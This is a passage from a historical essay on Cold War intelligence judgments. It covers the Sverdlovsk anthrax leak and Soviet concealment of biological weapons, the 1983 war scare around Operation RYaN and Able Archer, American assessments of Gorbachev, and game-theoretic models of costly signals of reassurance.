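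The dispute grew outside the government. In April 1988 the National Academy of Sciences in Washington held a public meeting on the outbreak. Einsel told the CIA's deputy director in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (1988) that other institutions would hold more meetings. That September the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the American evidence "largely discredited". It treated Sverdlovsk together with "yellow rain", an American allegation that communist forces had used toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. The government's weak case about yellow rain may have made its better case about Sverdlovsk less credible.

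The issue included an article by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and a team of Russian and American researchers interviewed survivors and examined public health records. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), they showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching south from the military facility. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not normally cause cases along the path of the wind, so the team concluded that spores had escaped from the facility. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* gives the death toll as 68. Washington had therefore been right about the leak and the treaty violation, although the first press reports had greatly exaggerated the number of deaths.

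### What the defectors changed

By then Western governments had better evidence. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main Soviet laboratories, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. An accident with old stocks could have explained the outbreak, but not his account. In March 1990 Britain and the United States asked Moscow to close the programme, and Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen further approaches by July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers prove he knew about it. Hoffman (2010) published internal documents that show Soviet leaders debating how to keep up the deception.

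### The visits of 1991

The two sides also agreed to visit each other's laboratories. An American and British team went first, in January 1991. Alibek, who had directed the concealment of the Soviet programme since 1988, was one of its hosts. British and American leaders kept pressing Gorbachev afterwards, so the tour had not reassured them.

Thirteen Soviet scientists, officers, diplomats and spies arrived in the United States that December. The GRU had shown them satellite photographs of suspicious buildings at the four sites on their route. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, had told a member of the group, Grigory Shcherbakov, to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons. American managers at Fort Detrick had rehearsed by playing sceptical Soviet visitors.

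The Americans' helpfulness made their guests more suspicious. Alibek knew that his own technicians had learned to give visitors smooth answers, so he gave little weight to the Americans' smooth answers. At Fort Detrick the group demanded to see a building that Soviet intelligence had identified as a test chamber. It contained a pile of grey powder, which the hosts said was road salt, and the group's military leader, Colonel Vasiliev, tasted some to check. Another officer climbed onto a laboratory bench and began taking down ceiling tiles.

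Alibek changed his mind because he saw evidence that the Americans would have found hard to stage. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet programme. At Dugway, a test site in Utah, some buildings looked like Soviet weapons facilities, but they held no animals or cages and their doors had rusted. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the army had once filled bomblets with biological agents, dust covered the floor around the old waste tanks, and Alibek picked up a notebook dated 1973. Scientists in the former filling plant were now studying how to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs. He left Pine Bluff convinced that the Americans had stopped, though he accepted that a secret programme might exist at a site the group had not asked to see.

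Lev Sandakchiev, who directed a Soviet virus laboratory, had reached the same conclusion at Dugway. Vasiliev saw the same empty buildings and called the trip "eyewash". At Pine Bluff another officer, Colonel Zukov, stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it was really a water tower. These officers would have seen evidence of a weapons programme whether the laboratories were active or empty, because they took empty ones to mean that the Americans had hidden it well.

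Kalinin and Shcherbakov attached a summary to the delegation's report, claiming that the delegation's observations proved that an American weapons programme existed. The military directorate in charge of the Soviet programme recommended that offensive research continue. Alibek resigned from Biopreparat in protest. His memoir is the main source for what the visitors thought. He wrote it after quarrelling with Kalinin and moving to the United States, so it may be unfair to the people who disagreed with him, but it is consistent with what happened next.

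In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and ordered it to stop, but he did not remove the officials who had run it. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological facilities. Russian negotiators obstructed the talks on arranging this access until the talks ended in 1996, and under Vladimir Putin the government returned to claiming that all the Soviet work had been defensive. In 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, who could not know whether offensive work continued there.

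## Soviet fear of nuclear attack and how the West read it, 1981–1990

While Soviet laboratories were secretly making biological weapons, the KGB was watching the West for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. No Western government was planning one. American analysts argued for the rest of the decade about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack or were pretending to.

### Operation RYaN

The KGB began Operation RYaN, named after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, in 1981 under its chairman, Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982. Senior Soviet commanders remembered Germany's surprise invasion of 1941, and their nuclear forces were less secure than their size suggested. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) that most Soviet missile submarines were normally in port, that no bombers stood ready for immediate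 take-off, and that probably no more than three leaders could authorise a launch.

NATO planned to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983. Warsaw Pact sources gave the missile a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach targets around Moscow, but its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, which was too short. The Soviets calculated that the deployment would cut Moscow's warning of a first strike to about eight minutes. The overestimate of the missile's range therefore made an attack seem more plausible.

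KGB officers were to look for signs of preparation in politics, military activity, intelligence work, civil defence and the economy. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles gives examples from the KGB's lists, including unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving receptions at the same time, large blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, transfers of assets to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB sent a preliminary list to some stations abroad in February 1983 but did not settle on the final 292 indicators until 1986.

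A computer model was supposed to combine such reports with other data. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the model's database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and reports that the model rated Soviet power in 1984 at 45 per cent of American power. The KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. Because the model relied on that assumption, it could measure how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind but could not test whether this made an attack likely.

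Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said that stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Suppose a station watches for 292 signs, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary week for innocent reasons. About 15 will appear in a typical week. Without years of peacetime figures for comparison, an analyst in Moscow who receives those 15 reports, and hears nothing about the other 277 signs, cannot tell whether the week was unusual. If a station would send alarming reports whether or not the West was preparing for war, each report is very weak evidence of preparation (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). But a reader who already fears an attack may count each one as confirmation. Moscow may then ask for more reports, and officers who look harder will find more signs.

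American agencies may have added to the false evidence, as they had with biological weapons a decade earlier. The FBI told the Advisory Board that some double agents had passed the Soviets material about American military programmes. The Soviets could have read that material as evidence that the United States had both the ability and the intention to strike first.

### Able Archer 83

By autumn 1983 US-Soviet relations were near their worst since the early Cold War. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March and announced a missile defence programme the same month. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and in October American troops invaded Grenada.

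Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In 1983 it concluded a much larger series of manoeuvres. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the fictional scenario. In the scenario, proxy wars in Yemen, Syria and Iran drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then invaded West Germany with chemical weapons. From 7 to 11 November, NATO staff practised responding with limited nuclear strikes and then an all-out attack.

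Some features of the exercise could have worried an observer. In the wider manoeuvres, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Commanders moved to an alternate war headquarters and practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some American aircraft taxied out of hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The National Security Council tried to make the exercise look less threatening by keeping Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it.

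The Soviet response was unusually large. Jones and colleagues list more than 36 intelligence flights and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would fire them. They also list a halt to all other military flying from 4 to 10 November, which probably kept aircraft available for combat. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. American intelligence was slow to notice. The halt in flying overlapped with the holiday for the Bolshevik Revolution, so it did not seem abnormal at first.

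Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw the air alert and recommended that American forces not raise their readiness in response. He did not know about the wider evidence of Soviet anxiety. An American alert during a nuclear exercise would have given the Soviets a serious warning sign.

Gordievsky told his British handlers about growing paranoia in Moscow. He later described an urgent telegram from KGB headquarters that reached London on 8 or 9 November and reported an alert at American bases. He inferred that Moscow thought the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

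### The American estimates of 1984

In a December 1983 analysis, published by the National Security Archive, the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. When the British ambassador raised the matter with the State Department, the department's intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical briefing to discourage him. Some American officials suspected that Britain was using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles.

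In May 1984 the intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984). Its analysts "strongly" believed that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They had found no general mobilisation and no tone of fear in Soviet diplomatic messages. The war talk had become less intense since late 1983 and was obviously meant to turn Western opinion against the missiles. Soviet exercises followed plans made months or years ahead. Moscow had responded to Able Archer by raising the readiness of only selected air units, which the analysts took as proof that it did not expect an attack.

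They also pointed to Soviet restraint, such as the mild reaction when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua in March. But a government that feared an attack might also avoid giving its enemy a pretext, so restraint was weak evidence against fear. A partial alert was similarly ambiguous, because the Soviets might have been preparing their defences carefully to avoid raising tensions, as some intelligence officials later told the Advisory Board. The Board added that analysts had apparently assumed that units they knew nothing about had not raised their readiness.

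In the estimate, the analysts thought Soviet leaders were seriously worried about the long-term American arms build-up, and that official propaganda might have made the Soviet security services anxious. They admitted that they knew too little about how Moscow interpreted American exercises, because nobody had compared the two sides' movements in detail. But they rated the probability that top leaders were seriously worried about imminent nuclear war as "very low".

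In June, CIA director William Casey sent Reagan a memorandum based on work by military warning specialists. They had found that the Soviet Union had stopped lending army transport for the harvest, converted tractor plants to make tanks, delayed troop rotations and lengthened military service. Casey argued that such expensive measures made Soviet expressions of concern more credible. Reagan called the events "really scary".

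This reasoning relied on costly signals, which were a better test than the tone of speeches. But the measures showed only that Soviet leaders were serious about preparing for war. A government that feared an attack would have taken them, and so would one that wanted to be able to threaten others. Casey himself introduced the list as evidence of increasing Soviet aggressiveness. A second estimate in August repeated May's conclusion and gave an ordinary explanation for nearly every unusual measure. For example, analysts attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a single exercise, but the posts kept operating long after the exercise ended.

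### The Advisory Board's inquiry

Gordievsky escaped from the Soviet Union in 1985, and his full report, with documents from KGB headquarters, reached a small group of American officials that October. By 1988 the intelligence agencies accepted that concern among Soviet leaders had led to RYaN, but they put this in a restricted annex that few policymakers would see. Perroots protested as he retired in January 1989. The Advisory Board then read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It reported to the first President Bush in February 1990, and the government declassified much of the report in 2015.

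The Board concluded that Soviet leaders had thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, and that Washington might inadvertently have put relations between the two countries on a "hair trigger". It relied on the military measures, secret speeches and orders, and sources that had become available after 1984, and gave particular weight to all of these taken together. A CIA *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* records an earlier disagreement on this point, with some officials arguing that the Soviet actions were unconnected and that observers were reading any pattern into them. The Board's method did carry that risk, because anyone who collects only a large military's unusual actions over several years will probably find a worrying pattern, much as RYaN's officers did.

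The Board's criticism of the analysts' methods is more convincing, because it does not depend on whether the fear was real. The analysts had offered one confident conclusion about leaders whose thinking they admitted they hardly knew. The Board wanted them to set out three possibilities: that the Soviets were bluffing, that factions in Moscow were exaggerating the threat for their own purposes, or that the leaders were afraid. For each, the analysts should have estimated how likely it was and how much harm would result from wrongly rejecting it.

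Weighing the possible harms can justify reassuring a rival as well as hedging against one. If ignoring real Soviet fear would do ten times as much harm as taking a bluff seriously, a president who saw only a 20% chance that the fear was real could reasonably have made military exercises less provocative.

### The historians' dispute

Many historians have gone further than the Board and described Able Archer as a near miss, in which the Soviet Union considered striking first. Miles rejects this, drawing on archives from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. He found that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month earlier, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence had told his East German counterparts that the central decisions about it had not yet been made.

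Eastern observers also knew that Able Archer was an exercise. An East German military paper described the scenario in advance and explained that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Czechoslovak report on the whole series of manoeuvres gave Able Archer little more than a page. In Moscow, the Politburo's first two meetings after the exercise dealt mainly with domestic affairs, although it had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down. Former Soviet generals and officials later denied that anyone had thought an attack was imminent.

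Miles also cites a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it at once and the General Staff accepted his judgement. Commanders who expected an attack would probably have questioned him.

Miles argues that historians depend mostly on Gordievsky for the claim that Able Archer itself caused panic. Researchers have not found his telegram, and KGB officers who served in Washington did not remember one like it. Gordievsky may have misinterpreted the rumours that KGB stations had to pass on. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a senior officer on the General Staff in 1983, accused him of inventing stories to improve his standing in the West, though Akhromeev had his own reasons to deny that the Soviet command had panicked.

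Those who think the scare was real can reply that the most important KGB and military files in Moscow remain closed, and that East European allies may not have known what Soviet leaders feared. This objection is weaker for RYaN, because the KGB relied heavily on East German intelligence to carry it out, according to the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum*. Jones and colleagues stress that only the Advisory Board had access to all the American intelligence files on both sides' actions. Miles answers that these files show what Americans believed about Soviet fears, which doesn't prove that the Soviets had those fears. But the files also record what Soviet forces did. Routine caution during a large exercise could explain the extra reconnaissance flights more easily than it could explain the movement of nuclear weapons.

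Sources also disagree about when the alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, which would make little sense if Moscow feared that phase would be cover for a real attack. But according to the Board, most Soviet military aircraft were grounded until the 10th.

Miles gives strong evidence against the claim that the Soviet leadership nearly launched a war. His evidence against the Board's more limited claim is weaker, because he also describes Soviet leaders worrying that American missiles and missile defences would eventually allow the United States to strike without fear of retaliation. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of the East German security service that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Soviet leaders probably did fear American superiority, while some military units took precautions against a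 surprise attack that the leaders did not think was imminent. If so, the analysts of 1984 were right that nobody at the top expected war soon, but they were too sure of it and too quick to assume that the signs of anxiety were staged.

### Fear mistaken for propaganda

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. Acheson had reasoned similarly about NATO in 1949. McFarlane also wondered why Moscow had not raised the fear through diplomats if it was real. But Andropov had warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, in June 1983 that war could come through miscalculation. Reagan had sent an emissary to Moscow with a message for Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, but the Soviets would not receive him.

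The analysts had good reason to call Soviet war talk propaganda, since the Kremlin used it to campaign abroad against the missiles and to demand discipline and sacrifice at home. But a government that really feared attack could have made the same speeches for the same purposes, so they were little help in judging whether the fear was real.

Secret orders were better evidence, because the KGB had no obvious reason to deceive its own stations. In May 1984 the analysts knew about some of these orders but dismissed them as propaganda repeated within the Soviet bureaucracy. An American estimate of July 1985 found it very doubtful that Moscow had meant the orders to leak, since the Soviets could not have controlled the timing or content of a leak.

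The two misreadings could reinforce each other. Western officials who believed Soviet alerts were a bluff had reason to stand firm and continue the exercises, which would give Soviet officers more cause for alarm. The State Department asked for a version of the May estimate to share with NATO allies, but that version left out Able Archer and the Soviet response to it, so the allies had less chance to correct the error.

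Reagan took seriously the possibility that the Soviets were afraid before most of his analysts did. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise ended, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He still found the fear puzzling, and wondered in the same entry what the Soviets had that anyone would want.

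## American readings of Gorbachev, 1985–1990

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, sixteen months after Reagan wrote in his diary about Soviet fear of attack. Over the next five years Gorbachev made concessions that few in Washington had expected, and senior Americans disagreed about what the concessions meant. Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, came to believe that Soviet aims had changed. The Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, never did, and the intelligence agencies held to their old view until at least mid-1989.

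### The nuclear test moratorium

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev promised a pause of five months, then extended it several times. The United States did not join, and conducted more than twenty nuclear tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

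The Reagan administration dismissed the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing as propaganda. The Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, so its weapons designers would lose little from a short pause, and it could resume testing at any time. A government that only wanted to embarrass Washington might well have made the same offer. The propaganda explanation became a little weaker with each extension, because Soviet designers were losing time while American ones kept working.

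American officials also objected that nobody could verify a complete test ban. Large underground explosions register on seismometers worldwide, but small ones are harder to tell from earthquakes. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place instruments near each country's main test site. That July, American seismologists set up their first station in Kazakhstan, close to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. Soviet governments had long resisted foreign monitoring on their territory, calling it a cover for spying.

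The station was better evidence of good faith than the moratorium, since a government planning small secret tests would have had good reason to keep the instruments out. But seismometers can only help show whether a country is testing, and a country may stop for many reasons. The monitoring also did not address the administration's other objection, that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones. Because of that objection, Washington would have refused to join the moratorium even if it had been certain that the Soviet Union was observing it, so its refusal is poor evidence of how it read Gorbachev.

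### Missiles, Afghanistan and the army in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing IIs that had alarmed Moscow in 1983. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, 1,846 to 846, and each side admitted the other's inspectors. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, but Moscow rejected the proposal.

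Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder* found that Gorbachev's acceptance of the American terms for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did much to make Reagan and Shultz reconsider his intentions. The intelligence agencies noted instead that the Soviet Union could still wage a nuclear war without the missiles the treaty banned. Both responses were reasonable. The agencies were assessing Soviet capabilities, and the treaty removed only a small part of the Soviet arsenal. Reagan and Shultz were judging Gorbachev's intentions, and he had accepted a bargain that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

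In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told Shultz that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. Gorbachev confirmed this publicly the following February, the withdrawal began that spring, and the last troops left in February 1989. Shultz saw the withdrawal as a break with the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow had claimed since 1968 a right to intervene wherever communist rule was in danger within the Eastern bloc. He took the doctrine to mean that Moscow never let go of a country once it controlled it. He therefore saw the withdrawal as more than the abandonment of a failing war, which even a government with aggressive plans elsewhere might choose.

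At a Communist Party conference in the summer of 1988, Gorbachev proposed competitive elections by secret ballot, limits on terms of office, independent courts, and freedom of speech and worship. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the proposals "nothing short of revolutionary in the Soviet context". They had nothing directly to do with the United States, which may have made them more convincing, because a government trying only to lull its rival could have found a way that didn't put its own party's monopoly of power at risk.

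On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men within two years, without asking for anything in return. Khrushchev had announced a larger cut in 1956, which Dulles attributed to a labor shortage. Gorbachev was more specific about the cuts, promising to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault and river-crossing units that an army would need for a surprise advance to the west. Western governments could watch for the departure of these units, and a Soviet Union preparing to attack would have wanted to keep them. Yarhi-Milo reports that American estimates of the military balance did not change until late 1989, after the Soviet Union had begun the cuts.

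### Who revised, and on what evidence

Yarhi-Milo used this period to test three accounts of how governments judge an adversary's intentions. According to the behaviour thesis, they look at actions that require a sacrifice, such as leaving a foreign war or signing a binding treaty. According to the capabilities thesis, they look at the size and growth of the adversary's forces. Her own selective attention thesis is that political leaders and intelligence agencies notice different evidence. Leaders give most weight to evidence that fits their existing theories and to vivid evidence, especially their impressions of people they have met. Agencies rely on what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons. She compared late Cold War Washington with the Carter administration and with Britain in the 1930s, using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. In each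 case she checked whether assessments changed when a thesis predicted they would, and whether the people making them gave the predicted reasons.

Reagan was slow to change his view of Soviet intentions. At the end of 1985 he said he had yet to see a break with past Soviet behaviour, and in 1986 he still had "no illusions" about ultimate Soviet intentions. He remained uncertain through the spring of 1987. Yarhi-Milo dates the decisive change in both Reagan's and Shultz's views to 1988, and attributes it to the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and the proposals for the party conference. This part of the record fits the behaviour thesis well.

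But Reagan himself gave another reason, that he had come to like Gorbachev. The two men met at four summits between November 1985 and May 1988, and Reagan wrote that their chemistry had "produced something very close to a friendship". Shultz similarly trusted Shevardnadze, and believed his private assurance about Afghanistan months before the public announcement. Reagan also gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union. He was impressed when some of them received exit permits, although Moscow gave up almost nothing by issuing them.

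Judging a rival by personal impressions is dangerous, as Yarhi-Milo's British case shows. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938 and came away believing that he had gained personal influence over Hitler and that Hitler would keep a promise made to him. Several members of his cabinet thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain changed his mind in March 1939, when Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. A skilled liar can make as good an impression in private as an honest man, so the likelihood ratio of such an impression may be close to 1, which would make it weak evidence of honesty. Unlike Chamberlain's impression of Hitler, Reagan's impression of Gorbachev agreed with other evidence by 1988.

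Weinberger had the most hawkish views of the three Americans at the start, and Gorbachev's actions did not change them. In his 1990 memoir, he acknowledged that Gorbachev had dropped all his "non-negotiable" demands and given Reagan exactly the missile treaty he wanted. But he wrote that neither these concessions nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had given up its long-term aggressive designs. He told an interviewer in 2002 that Gorbachev was still a committed communist. Weinberger treated doctrine as the best guide to intentions, as Dulles had done with Stalin's writings.

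Yarhi-Milo had less evidence about Weinberger than about Reagan, because Weinberger's private papers were still classified and she relied on his memoirs and interviews. She considers several reasons why he did not revise his view, including his lack of contact with Soviet leaders. He also left office in November 1987, before most of the important concessions. But he kept his view for years after he had any budget to defend, which makes it less likely that he held it because a frightening enemy helped him get money from Congress.

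From 1985 to 1987, the agencies concluded in their joint assessments, known as National Intelligence Estimates, that Gorbachev wanted better relations to slow American rearmament while he repaired the Soviet economy. They judged that his long-term aim was to preserve and extend Soviet power. A late 1987 estimate described his accommodating manner as a deception meant to win friends in poorer countries. Yarhi-Milo found no change in the agencies' view of Soviet objectives in the available estimates until mid-1989. An estimate published five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

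These analysts judged Soviet aims largely by the country's weapons. The Soviet Union was still modernising its nuclear forces, and the agencies overestimated both those forces and Soviet military spending. Their reasoning was also partly circular, because they projected future forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then used the projections as evidence of those intentions. A joint estimate can also conceal disagreement, and as early as 1986 the CIA's own office of Soviet analysis worried that the projections were inflated.

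The estimates resemble Holsti's description of Dulles in one respect. Analysts recognised that Soviet conduct had become more cooperative, attributed this to economic weakness, and still assumed that Soviet aims were the same. The weakness was real, so the explanation was not absurd. But Shultz lost confidence in the agencies' reports and clashed repeatedly over them with Robert Gates, one of the CIA's most senior officials. The CIA also failed to foresee the Afghan withdrawal and the unilateral troop cuts, which are easier to explain if its account of Gorbachev was incomplete.

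### The Bush review of 1989

George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 less convinced by Gorbachev than Reagan had been. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that month that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble inside the Western alliance. In February Bush ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union, and high-level diplomacy slowed while officials worked on it. The review produced few new ideas, and Secretary of State James Baker later dismissed it as "mush".

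Some of the doubt was about how long Gorbachev would last. In April 1989 the new Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, predicted that he would fail and that a more hostile leader might replace him. This concern could be valid even if Reagan had judged Gorbachev correctly. It is a stronger reason to seek agreements that a successor would find hard to reverse, such as the destruction of missiles or the withdrawal of whole divisions, than to delay them.

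In a speech on 12 May 1989, Bush proposed to move "beyond containment", but said that Moscow had to earn a new relationship by its deeds. His conditions included smaller Soviet forces, self-determination for Eastern Europe and more political freedom at home. Eisenhower had drawn up a similar list in 1953. The conditions were demanding, but by listing them Bush had said what would change his mind, and much of it then happened. Poland held partly free elections in June and had a non-communist prime minister by August. The Berlin Wall opened in November, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. When Bush met Gorbachev off Malta in December, he offered to support Gorbachev's reforms and ease restrictions on trade.

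### How much a signal must cost

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a model of reassurance and applied it to Gorbachev. The model offers one explanation for why the moratorium persuaded hardly anyone but later acts persuaded a president. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version of the model with simple payoffs.

Two states each choose twice whether to cooperate or defect, usually with less at stake the first time. Each state is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and knows its own type but not the other's. Either type gets 0 if both states defect and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. If the other state cooperates, a trustworthy state gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. These two payoffs are reversed for an untrustworthy state, so it always prefers to defect.

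Let *t* be the probability that the other state is trustworthy, and let *α* be the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's. Suppose only trustworthy states cooperate in the first round, so any state that cooperates is believed to be trustworthy. A state benefits from being believed in the second round, and only if the other state is trustworthy. In that case, a trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, and an untrustworthy one gets 2 by exploiting its partner. If the other state is untrustworthy, either type gets 0. The expected gain from being believed is therefore 2*t* for either type.

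The expected loss from sending the signal differs between the types. An untrustworthy state that cooperates in the first round loses *α* whatever the other does, since it gets 1 instead of 2 from a partner that cooperates and −1 instead of 0 from one that defects. A trustworthy state also loses *α* if the other defects but gains *α* if the other cooperates, so its expected loss is *α*(1 − *t*) − *αt*, or *α*(1 − 2*t*).

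A signal separates the two types when it costs the untrustworthy state more than it would gain by deceiving its partner, and costs the trustworthy state less than it would gain from being believed:

*α* > 2*t* and *α*(1 − 2*t*) < 2*t*

Suppose a rival is thought to be trustworthy with probability 0.2, and the stakes are 0.5. The gain from being believed is 0.4. An untrustworthy state would have to give up 0.5 to cooperate, so it refuses. A trustworthy state would give up an expected 0.3, so it cooperates. If the stakes fell below 0.4, untrustworthy states would cooperate too, and cooperation would no longer show which states were trustworthy. If the stakes rose above 0.67, even a trustworthy state would find cooperation too risky.

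| Initial trust (*t*) | Smallest stakes that deter imitation | Largest stakes a trustworthy state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

Kydd concluded that two trustworthy states can always find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other at first. The table supports this conclusion, but it also shows that the range of suitable signals narrows as trust falls. At a trust level of 0.01, the signal has to be tiny and almost exactly the right size, and no government can measure the stakes of a treaty that precisely.

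By this standard, the moratorium probably gave up too little to be a convincing signal. Kydd regards the INF Treaty as Gorbachev's first important costly signal. But the model assumes that both sides know what each type of sender gives up by sending a signal. Yarhi-Milo's evidence casts doubt on this, since Weinberger and Shultz disagreed about whether the treaty would have made an aggressive Soviet Union give up anything that mattered.

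Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. They randomly gave each player one of the two sets of payoffs and told each player the probability that the other was trustworthy. The effects ran in the direction the model predicted. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first round's stakes were intermediate. Trustworthy players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. If half of all players were trustworthy, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of less than 1.5 and almost 6.

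Players cooperated much less often than the model predicts, though, and initial distrust reduced cooperation more than predicted. When players knew there was only a one-in-three chance that the other was trustworthy, 60 to 80 per cent of the trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, with no history of hostility and no weapons pointed at them. Real rivals might be more cautious, although they also have years to send further signals, while the players had only one chance.

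### Can great powers ever be confident?

Sebastian Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that the search for a convincing signal is mostly hopeless, because neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. A hostile state can usually copy any act that a peaceful one could safely risk, and an act risky enough to deter the hostile state would leave the peaceful one dangerously exposed. Great powers therefore cannot be confident of each other's intentions. A policy brief based on the article, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, describes how each then strengthens its forces and alliances, and the other responds in kind.

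Sebastian Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) claims that the two superpowers remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions from 1985 to 1990 and kept competing for security. There is plenty of evidence of uncertainty, including the intelligence estimates and the Bush administration's policy review. The continued competition is weaker support for his argument, because the United States may have kept rearming as a hedge even if Reagan's beliefs about the Soviet Union had changed greatly.

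Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015). In other work, Charles Glaser and Kydd have argued that a state does not need certainty before it cooperates. It has to compare the risk of being exploited with the risk of starting an arms race against a rival that may be peaceful, and sometimes the second is worse. In Kydd's model, a peaceful state is always somewhat more willing than a hostile one to risk being exploited, so there must be some signal that only the peaceful state would send. Mark Haas, who also replied to Rosato, stresses domestic change. He found that most American leaders doubted Gorbachev's commitment to liberal reform until he proposed major democratic institutions. Greater tolerance and respect for human rights had not been enough to convince them.

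These replies do not refute Rosato's strongest point, that even an accurate reading describes only what a leader wants now. Cheney was right to ask what would happen if Gorbachev fell, and hard-liners did try to overthrow him in August 1991. But Rosato's conclusion holds only if doubt stays so large that reading the other side's intentions makes no difference to policy, and American policy towards the Soviet Union changed greatly between 1985 and 1990. Yoder and Haynes reach a similar position from their experiment. They think rational states should not assume the worst about each other, but that real decision makers are more distrustful than a rational model allows.

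### Persuasion or decline

The Soviet economy had been in serious trouble since the mid-1970s, and a declining superpower might have retreated whatever its leaders wanted. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) puts most weight on this material decline. Some Americans saw the connection at the time. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev's economic plans required more foreign trade, a cheaper army, fewer commitments in poor countries and stable relations with the West.

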